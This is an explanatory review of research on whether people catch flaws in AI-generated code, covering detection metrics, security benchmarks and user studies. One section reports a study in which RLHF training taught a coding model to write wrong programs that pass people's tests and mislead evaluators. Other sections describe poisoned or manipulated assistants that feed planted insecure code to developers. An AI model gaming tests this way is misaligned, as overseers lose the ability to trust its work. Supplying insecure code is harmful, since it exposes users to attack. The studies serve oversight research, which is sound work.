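# How well people detect planted and natural flaws in AI-generated code and research papers

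## What does it mean to detect a flaw, and how is it measured?

Language models now write computer programs, analyse data and draft whole research papers. The usual safeguard against their mistakes is a person who reads the result before anyone relies on it, and this works only as well as that person can notice errors. In software, the reader is often a reviewer who approves or rejects a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. In research, the reader may be a co-author, a peer reviewer or whoever asked for the analysis.

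Lawmakers also rely on people's ability to detect flaws. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. It adds that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise holds that adding a human to an automated decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

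### Why checking can be hard

An old argument that people will struggle with this job comes from factories and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers what remains for a human operator once engineers have automated whatever they can in a plant, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both duties require knowledge that operators used to gain by running the plant by hand. Manual skill fades without practice. Knowledge of how the process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and it becomes harder to recall the less often a person uses it. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become inexperienced by the time something unusual goes wrong and they have to step in. Bainbridge also mentioned a worry that the first generation of monitors, who had once done the work themselves, were relying on skills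 that their successors would never acquire.

Programmers have begun to describe something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

Monitoring is difficult even for someone whose skills are fresh. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right. The operator cannot retrace them in real time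 and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The closest equivalent in software is a silent defect, a bug in code that runs and passes the tests supplied with it.

The analogy is limited because much of what Bainbridge described comes from having to act on a changing process within seconds or minutes, whereas a code reviewer can stop, reread and run the program again. She concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her paper gives a reason to expect that people will miss things, but it does not estimate how many.

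### Planted flaws and natural flaws

To calculate what share of the flaws a reviewer caught, experimenters need to know how many there were. The simplest way to know is to plant the flaws, which means adding errors to code or text on purpose. Every participant then faces the same errors, so the experimenters can compare one person with another. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) designed a commercial test of how well employees work with an AI assistant. They planted errors only in tasks where the candidate checks the assistant's draft, to ensure there were errors to find. In other tasks, they let the assistant make its own mistakes. They modelled the planted errors on unsupported additions and omissions, which published studies had found to be common in machine-written summaries.

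A detection rate measured with planted flaws applies only to the flaws the experimenters chose, which may or may not resemble the ones models make unprompted. In a programming experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after their interviews, participants repaired the planted silent defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, and the pilot sessions had given no sign of such a gap. An average over tasks that different depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Experimenters also decide how often flaws occur, so a planted design cannot show how often they occur in ordinary work.

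A natural flaw is an error that the AI system or author made unprompted, and there is normally no complete list of such errors to check against. Studies of natural flaws can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes and put a lower limit on their number, but they measure detection much less well. If experts find five errors in a paper, nobody knows whether it contains five or twenty. Grading an ordinary reader against the experts' list doesn't help much. The errors missing from that list are probably the hard ones, which the reader would have missed too, so the reader's score will tend to be too high.

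Some experiments use natural flaws but still have an answer key. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's output. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, had written the assertions, and the mistakes were the models' own. The researchers could make an answer key because they counted an assertion as incorrect if at least one legitimate pair of input and output would make it raise an error. Three of them checked every item independently.

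That works for a single line with formal semantics, but it would not work for a misleading discussion section, where informed readers may disagree about whether there is a flaw. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) has the same difficulty with unfair outputs, because one has to choose a standard of fairness before counting how many an overseer catches.

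### Looking, noticing, understanding and fixing

"Caught the bug" can mean several things. The person may have looked where the flaw could be seen, or run a test that could reveal it. They may have noticed that something was off, or understood what was wrong and why it mattered. They may also have fixed the flaw, or at least stopped the work from going through. Gaube and colleagues make a coarser distinction between monitoring a system and intervening in it. They point out that error detection is effective only if the error is detectable, the overseer can identify it, and the available intervention works.

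One task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment illustrates these steps. The program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the version participants received ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example counts as looking, but it would not necessarily expose the problem. Testing a cancelled charge might seem sensible but would miss it, while testing one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The participant then has to notice that the balance is wrong, work out that the program left the refund out of the total, fix the code and confirm the fix.

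Participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, in 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35; in the other five, the evidence was on the screen but they did not understand it. They repaired the defect in 26 of the 30, and two more repairs came by other routes, for a total of 28. From the same sessions, one could therefore report that people checked the work 92% of the time, had the decisive evidence 49% of the time, or repaired the defect 39% of the time.

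Studies define detection differently, which makes their reported rates hard to compare. Dissanayake and colleagues count successful repairs, so a participant who understood the bug but fixed it incorrectly counts as a failure. Kaufman and colleagues score only whether participants accepted or rejected an assertion, so someone who rejected a wrong assertion for a bad reason, or on a guess, scored the same as someone who had found the error.

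### Hits, false alarms and d′

The detection rate, also called the hit rate or recall, is the share of existing flaws that a reviewer identifies. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer calls flawed. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw. For example, if a reviewer examines 100 proposed code changes and 10 are flawed, the prevalence is 10%.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
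|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound changes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

Prevalence is 10%, because 10 of the 100 changes are flawed. The reviewer flags 4 of those 10, a hit rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound changes, a false alarm rate of 10%. After review, 6 of the 87 accepted changes (6.9%) are still flawed. The reviewer made the right decision on 85 of the 100 changes, whereas approving everything unread would have been right for 90.

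Neither rate alone measures how well the reviewer can tell good work from bad, because both also depend on how ready the reviewer is to object. Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory, and Langer and colleagues propose using it for AI oversight. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model. Applied to code review, it supposes that each change gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Flawed changes arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects any change that passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

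d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. For the invented reviewer, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. A d′ of 0 would mean the reviewer could not tell flawed changes from sound ones. A d′ of 1.03 means that, given one flawed and one sound change side by side, the reviewer would pick the flawed one about 77% of the time. Someone who caught 90% of flaws with the same 10% false-alarm rate would have a d′ of 2.56.

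Now suppose the reviewer becomes more suspicious but no better at telling flawed changes from sound ones. With d′ still at 1.03, the hit rate could rise to 70%, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 31%, and some 28 sound changes would go back to their authors instead of 9. A study that recorded only hits would show a large improvement. Peh and colleagues make this objection to tests that score only the errors caught, and they address it by putting true but surprising statements next to the planted errors. The distinction also matters in factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the threshold, and the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

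How suspicious should a reviewer be? Peh and colleagues give the standard answer, which in the terms of the example reads:

β* = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (stakes on a sound change ÷ stakes on a flawed change)

β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be under "flawed" than under "sound" before rejection pays. The stakes on each kind of change are the value of judging it correctly plus the cost of judging it wrongly. With 90 sound changes to 10 flawed ones and equal stakes, β* is 9, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.03 who followed the rule would catch only about one flaw in twenty. The invented reviewer's actual threshold works out at about 2.2, which suits someone with roughly four times as much at stake on a flawed change as on a sound one. A low detection rate is therefore not proof of carelessness. It can be a reasonable response to rare or cheap errors, though it is a poor one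 if the errors are security holes.

The proportion of changes that are flawed also affects the quality of the accepted work. If half of 100 changes are flawed, a reviewer who rejects 40% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones will accept 75, of which 30 are flawed. If only 1 in 100 is flawed, under 1% of the changes the same reviewer accepts will be flawed, but about 96% of the rejections will be mistakes. Laboratory studies often use a far higher proportion of flawed work than a working reviewer would meet, so their detection rates cannot be used directly to predict the quality of approved work elsewhere.

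The measure assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for flawed and sound items, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that accept-or-reject data alone cannot test this. With only a few flaws per person, hit rates of 0% or 100% are common, and these make z infinite. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of flawed items for a hit rate or sound items for a false-alarm rate. Another adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound items. Research papers pose a more basic problem because they have no countable set of sound items. When a reviewer complains about something the experimenters did not plant, the complaint may be a false alarm or a natural flaw that the experimenters missed. Trials with manuscripts can therefore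 report a detection rate, but often no false-alarm rate to put it in context.

### Confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts and gets 90 of them right is well calibrated. Calibration matters because people decide whether to look again partly by how sure they feel. Poor calibration can contribute to overtrust, relying on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. It can also make people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system and discount evidence against it.

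The results of Kaufman and colleagues illustrate both sensitivity and calibration. Their programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they were not guessing; the pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.6. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. A rating scale like this cannot show whether "4" was the appropriate number, only whether confidence rises when people are right, and here it did not. Time was more informative, as participants spent an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

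Incomplete explanations could raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. When a comment beside the assertion left out part of what the assertion required, average confidence was 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment. Accuracy was 54% with the incomplete comment and 63% without a comment. The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but Kaufman and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy as anecdotal.

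## Do programmers notice security flaws in code from an AI assistant?

Suppose a website lets visitors download files from a folder called /safedir. Its programmer asks an AI assistant for a function that opens a file only if it is in that folder, and the assistant returns code that checks whether the requested path begins with "/safedir". When the programmer tests the function, it opens a file in the folder and rejects one from somewhere else. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so /safedir/../passwords.txt passes the check even though it leads out of the folder. A safe function would first work out where the path actually leads, which is called canonicalising it, and then check the result.

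Ordinary testing misses the flaw because it uses the kinds of requests the programmer had in mind, while an attacker looks for other kinds. To catch the mistake, the programmer has to think like an attacker or know that the code is missing a step. Users won't help much either. Someone will eventually complain about a program that ignores refunds, but a vulnerability can remain in a working program for years without anyone noticing except the person who exploits it.

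### How much there is to catch

Current models write a lot of code like this when a task gives them the opportunity. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had six coding agents rewrite it from a description that said what the code should do but didn't mention security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and passed the security tests in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. At least about two-thirds of each agent's working solutions failed the security tests.

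Other benchmarks give similar figures. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks, an agent running GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests 93% of the time and the security tests 28% of the time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of 105 C and C++ tasks on which the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time.

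In ordinary code, the share of vulnerable changes is likely to be lower than three in four, because these benchmarks test models where human programmers had already made mistakes, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the harder cases. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to an AI tool. Automated analysis detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of them, though scanners miss some flaws and people may have edited the files before publishing them. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks they had selected for being prone to problems, and scanners flagged possible security flaws in about a third.

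Some of the more alarming results are very weak evidence. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write nine office scripts and report that every script was exploitable. They used another AI tool, Claude Code, to review the scripts and told it to list at most five flaws in each. It listed exactly five for every script, 45 in total. Because the study included no secure scripts for comparison, there is no way to tell how many of the 45 were false alarms.

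How often AI-generated code contains security flaws therefore depends heavily on what the code does. Around one file in eight could be flawed across a typical repository, and far more in the parts that handle uploads, passwords or database queries.

### Two early experiments

Research on whether people catch security flaws in AI-generated code began in 2022 with two experiments on Codex, an early family of OpenAI models for writing code. Their results seem to contradict each other.

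In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five short tasks, including the file path function above. Thirty-three had a Codex assistant that they could query as they liked, and 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Participants knew from the instructions that the problems were security-related. The table shows the share of each group whose answer contained no security mistakes.

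| Task | With assistant (33 people) | Without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

The percentages represent very few people; only four participants in each group got the file path task right. Some of the differences were statistically significant on their own. For example, 36% of the assistant's users and 7% of the others left their database open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. But once Perry and colleagues controlled for programming experience, student status and security classes, the overall effect of having the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The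 result is suggestive, but people often cite it as though it were firmer.

On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident than those without it that their answers were secure. Among those who used it, participants with insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more. In the file path task, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, while the four with secure answers gave it 1.5.

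Perry and colleagues used screen recordings to see how participants missed the flaws. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside /safedir. The assistant returned code that checked how the path began, and the participant accepted it. Another, working on message signing, fixed a missing import, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted code that was correct but insecure. The people who solved the file path task securely either already knew about canonicalising paths or came across it while searching the web. Participants using the assistant may have had less reason to search.

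In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. Half had an assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. The assistant used a weaker Codex model than the one in the other experiment. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and noted the security bugs.

The researchers tested whether severe bugs per line of code were at most 10% more common with the assistant, not whether the assistant made code safer. They borrowed this method from drug trials, where a treatment has to work but its side effects only have to be not much worse than the alternative's. The data supported the 10% limit for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), and the support was slightly weaker for functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06). The average number of severe bugs per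 line was lower with the assistant, but the average per function was higher (2.21 with it, 2.09 without).

The assistant made little difference to security. With or without it, functions that passed the supplied tests still contained more than two severe weaknesses each, on average. Many of these were missing checks for null pointers, which the researchers counted strictly, but others were more dangerous. One second-year student accepted a suggestion unchanged, and it passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would have made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for the name.

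Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs in the assisted programs came from. People had written 60% of that code and 63% of its bugs, so they introduced bugs at about the same rate per line as the model. The researchers also tracked suggestions containing one type of memory error over time. Twenty-four participants finished with that error in their code, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion. One participant received 69 suggestions containing the error and accepted five. Not accepting the other 64 is weak evidence that the participant noticed the error, because it was still in four places in the finished code.

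### Why the two results differ

The programming language probably explains part of the gap. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task. Later, Improta and colleagues compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions of the same functions. In Python and Java, scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions. In C, the human code had more of the high-severity findings. This is only indirect support, because the study used different models from the 2022 experiments.

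The kind of help also differed. Perry's participants could request a whole answer and paste it in, while Sandoval's students received short completions inside a program they were mostly writing themselves. The two studies measured security differently too. A single missing step was enough to make one of Perry's short answers insecure, whereas Sandoval's team counted bugs per line in long programs that contained many bugs.

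*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, June 2026), a retrospective, makes much the same point about C. Everyone finds it hard to write C securely, and when both groups make many mistakes, a difference between them is hard to see. Sandoval adds that the answer could be different for server-side web code, where injection and login flaws dominate, and that code no worse than the control group's can still be unsafe.

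Both experiments compared the security of finished code, so neither measured how often users caught flaws in the model's suggestions. The security of finished code also depends on how many flaws the model suggested. A careless user with a good model could submit a program as secure as one from a careful user with a bad model.

### When the experimenters know the suggestion is insecure

Later researchers got around this by making sure that the assistant's suggestions contained particular flaws. For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. Ten had a tool that generated whole blocks of code from a description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had neither. None of them knew that the tools would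 suggest insecure code. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, look up records in a database and run a system command, which together gave them four chances to introduce a security flaw.

| Flaw in the finished code | Code generator | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
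| Database open to injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System open to command injection | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Developers using the code generator produced vulnerable code in 34 of 40 cases. Three developers avoided two vulnerabilities each, for different reasons. One, who was clearly thinking about security, rewrote the database query and filtered the input to the system command. This developer also tried to generate a random encryption key, but ran into errors, ran short of time and used the tool's fixed key. Another skipped the tool for one task because she wanted to think of her own solution first. The third doubted that the tool's code would work, and said that copying it would be fine if it were reliable.

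Developers without a tool did much better on encryption and system commands, yet the interviews and recordings give little sign that they checked more carefully. Four of them found the same web page, which happened to contain a sound example of encryption. The eight who avoided command injection used a function whose default setting is safe, without considering the setting. Nearly everyone failed the database task, and the one developer whom Oh and colleagues credit with a secure answer said it came about unintentionally while removing errors. Hardly anyone in the experiment was reviewing code for security. The groups differed mostly in what they started from, and an assistant with bad suggestions is a worse starting point than good documentation.

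Working in security did not obviously help. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool replaced the fixed key, while two of the twelve other developers did. Interviews showed that most of the specialists knew about the problems, but they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding". With only four specialists in each group, the sample is too small to show that expertise doesn't help. The tasks also paid $12 and were unrelated to anyone's job, and people may well take more care over code they will have to answer for.

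*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 21 participants at Georgia Tech, mostly graduate students with formal security training. They used ChatGPT on set programming tasks, and the code that reached them contained two kinds of planted vulnerability. In one experiment, 7 of 8 participants submitted code with both kinds, and in the other, 10 of 13 missed both.

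Only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One thought the ChatGPT page lacked a secure connection, but still submitted vulnerable code. The other noticed that the text they had pasted looked wrong and submitted clean code, but assumed the odd text was something a previous participant had left on the clipboard. Most of the rest had little to say, and one wrote, "I did not detect anything unusual".

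Samples this small leave the true rates very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to nearly 100% for 7 misses out of 8, and about 46% to 95% for 10 out of 13. The results are good evidence that people with security training commonly miss these flaws, but they don't show clearly whether the rate is nearer to half or to nine in ten. Ryu and colleagues also looked for what made people vigilant. Participants who said they considered that a model's output might be malicious missed fewer flaws (r = −0.44, p = 0.04), but this was one of nine factors tested, so a single result of this strength could easily be luck. Confidence and programming skill showed no reliable relationship with misses.

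### Distrust without checking

Perhaps these participants trusted the assistant too much, in which case sceptical users should do better. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 students in an undergraduate security class, all of whom had used AI programming tools before. Of these, 31 said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code and 11 said they trusted it. The students then did two programming tasks with an assistant that suggested insecure code. The instructions never mentioned security.

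On the encryption task, 58 of the 61 participants submitted the weak encryption mode that the assistant suggested. On the system command task, 60 of the 61 submitted code with the security flaw. Of the 31 participants who had said they distrusted AI-generated code, 28 still submitted the weak encryption mode.

Only one of the 61 students demonstrably caught a flaw. Three avoided the weak encryption, but two of them had named a secure mode in their request, so they prevented the flaw instead of spotting it. The third received the insecure suggestion and submitted something better, and was also the only one to remove the flaw in the other task. Park and colleagues point out that all three had expressed distrust, and suggest that scepticism is a useful first step. That is hard to judge from three people, since half the class was sceptical to begin with.

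The study had no group working without the assistant, so some students might have written the same flaws by themselves. The developers in Oh's experiment who had no tool are a rough comparison, since they faced the same two weaknesses. One of nine chose the weak encryption mode, and two of ten left the system command open. These developers were experienced professionals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the students' flaws came from the assistant's suggestions.

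After the tasks, each student received a report explaining the flaws in their code. Among the 21 students whose earlier and later survey answers could be matched, the number expressing distrust rose from 10 to 15. This increase may not make their code much more secure, since distrust had not guaranteed secure code the first time. Park and colleagues did not test the students' coding again.

Park and colleagues think that distrust helped so little because the students had the knowledge but failed to apply it unprompted. They note that 51 of the 61 had completed security coursework, but passing a course does not prove that someone can recognise a flaw. A quiz in Oh and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt it. The researchers showed 238 people, mostly computer science students, two pieces of code and asked them to point out the vulnerable lines. Participants did not need to be suspicious,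 because the researchers had told them that a vulnerability was there. Still, 41% found a flaw in how one program handled its keys, 18.5% found one in the other's encryption, and only 8.4% found both. More than 80% of the participants had reported some experience in computer security.

Other evidence supports Park's view. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched them do security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers planted no flaws, so any that appeared came from the model. None of the engineers who did the coding tasks included security requirements in their first request, though some had described the relevant risks minutes earlier. Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it comes later and competes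 with deadlines. For example, a programmer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the user's input, while one who receives a finished query can read it and see that it works without ever considering how the input is inserted.

Reminders should help if programmers miss flaws largely because they forget to look. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions from a manipulated ChatGPT, such as an obsolete method of protecting passwords. Security prompts and guidelines reduced how much of the insecure code they used. This result is consistent with developers knowing more about security than they apply, but guidelines also teach people what to look for, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

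## Do people catch bugs when an AI agent's code passes its tests?

Dissanayake and colleagues included a reminder of this kind in their programming experiment. They told participants that the automatic tests supplied with each task covered only basic functionality, so code could pass them and still break a requirement. Even so, participants failed to repair about three in five of the silent defects.

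The 36 participants all knew some Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each had six short tasks, such as working out what members owed or who came next on a waiting list. For each task, they read a brief and asked a coding agent to write a function, which the agent added directly to the file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before submitting, they had to run hidden tests, and the code had to pass.

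Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a silent defect for another, and had an obvious fault for the third. The obvious fault made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done.

Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people suspected the correct programs of having bugs, so the 39% repair rate cannot be compared with a false alarm rate. Success also varied greatly between tasks.

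| Task | What the program got wrong | Repaired | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
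| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The last row is the billing task described earlier. Some invented transactions illustrate why a passing test can be weak evidence:

| Transactions | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Charge of 40, cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
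| Charge of 40, refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Only the third test exposes the bug, and the participant has to know that the answer should be zero.

Nine of the 12 participants who had this bug repaired it, but only one of 12 repaired the bug in the timetable task. A single timetable entry from 9 to 11 may not look like a mistake when one class runs from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, whereas a customer still owing money after a full refund clearly does. Participants spent longer on the timetable task (8.7 minutes on average) than on billing (6.1), so haste doesn't explain the difference.

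### Where the misses happened

The researchers traced all 71 attempts through the logs, including participants' messages to the agent and the inputs they tried. This is where the attempts ended:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the bug but did not recognise it | 5 |
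| Recognised the bug but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the bug | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined any risk specific to the task. Most of these participants did check something, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without mentioning what might be wrong. One ran the test cases and the compulsory tests, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases.

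A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried it, and found that the program failed. The agent could have written the same test, but a user who doesn't know what the agent tested can't tell what it left out.

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success.

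### Confidence and effort

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they had missed (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they had not, a gap too small to be much help in identifying unrepaired defects.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects people caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check noticeably more than people who rated themselves low.

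Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing and retesting code after finding the bug, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led to success on the failed tasks. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%, against 43%), which would fit with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably indicate who was missing a bug.

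Quick acceptance is also hard to interpret. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students in a first-year course a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the wrong ones (rank correlation 0.73). This is partly true by definition, because someone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the wrong ones. Time spent looking at suggestions is a more independent measure, and it correlated only weakly with accepting wrong ones (−0.26).

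### Learning that passing code can be wrong

Dissanayake's participants repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were more useful. They produced evidence of the bug in 20 attempts and recognised it in 19, compared with 15 and 11 in the first round. The improvements in recognition and repair were statistically significant, but the increase in attempts that produced evidence was not.

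Practice may explain some of this, but participants had also just seen their results. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions before learning that one had failed, said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". If many people reasoned this way, the first-round rate of 28% is probably closer to what an unsuspecting user would achieve. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

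Visible failures, which might also remind people that the agent makes mistakes, had no apparent overall effect on how often participants repaired silent defects. They repaired roughly 40% whether the defects came before or after that round's visible failure. When the researchers then looked at timing, they found that participants had repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had dealt with a correct program in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people check more carefully again, and that a single success may have been enough to undo this.

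This conclusion rests on only 11 attempts by six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Their explanation also doesn't account for the size of the drop. If the warning wore off, people should have returned to a success rate of about 39%, the rate for those who had not yet seen a failure in that round, but they fell to 9%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, though chance or the particular six people involved could still partly explain it.

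### When a model learns to pass people's tests

The researchers in this experiment chose bugs that the tests would miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training can produce such bugs without anyone choosing them. Ten students judged programs that a small coding model wrote before and after a round of training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

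People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved more of them, including 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6%.

Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also tended to be harder to read, so students relied more on testing even though it was less useful for these programs. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

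The model was far weaker than today's models and the reward was crude, so the effect may differ in size for them, but the mechanism is more general. Training a model to pass a certain kind of test removes the bugs those tests catch but leaves the rest, so passing becomes weaker evidence that the code is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

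### Reviewing an assertion instead of the code

Some researchers have proposed that programmers read only an assertion about a function's output instead of the whole function. The computer then checks the assertion whenever the function runs. This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

Kaufman and colleagues tested this with 86 programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw ten functions, each with one assertion, and had to assume that the functions were correct. One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1].

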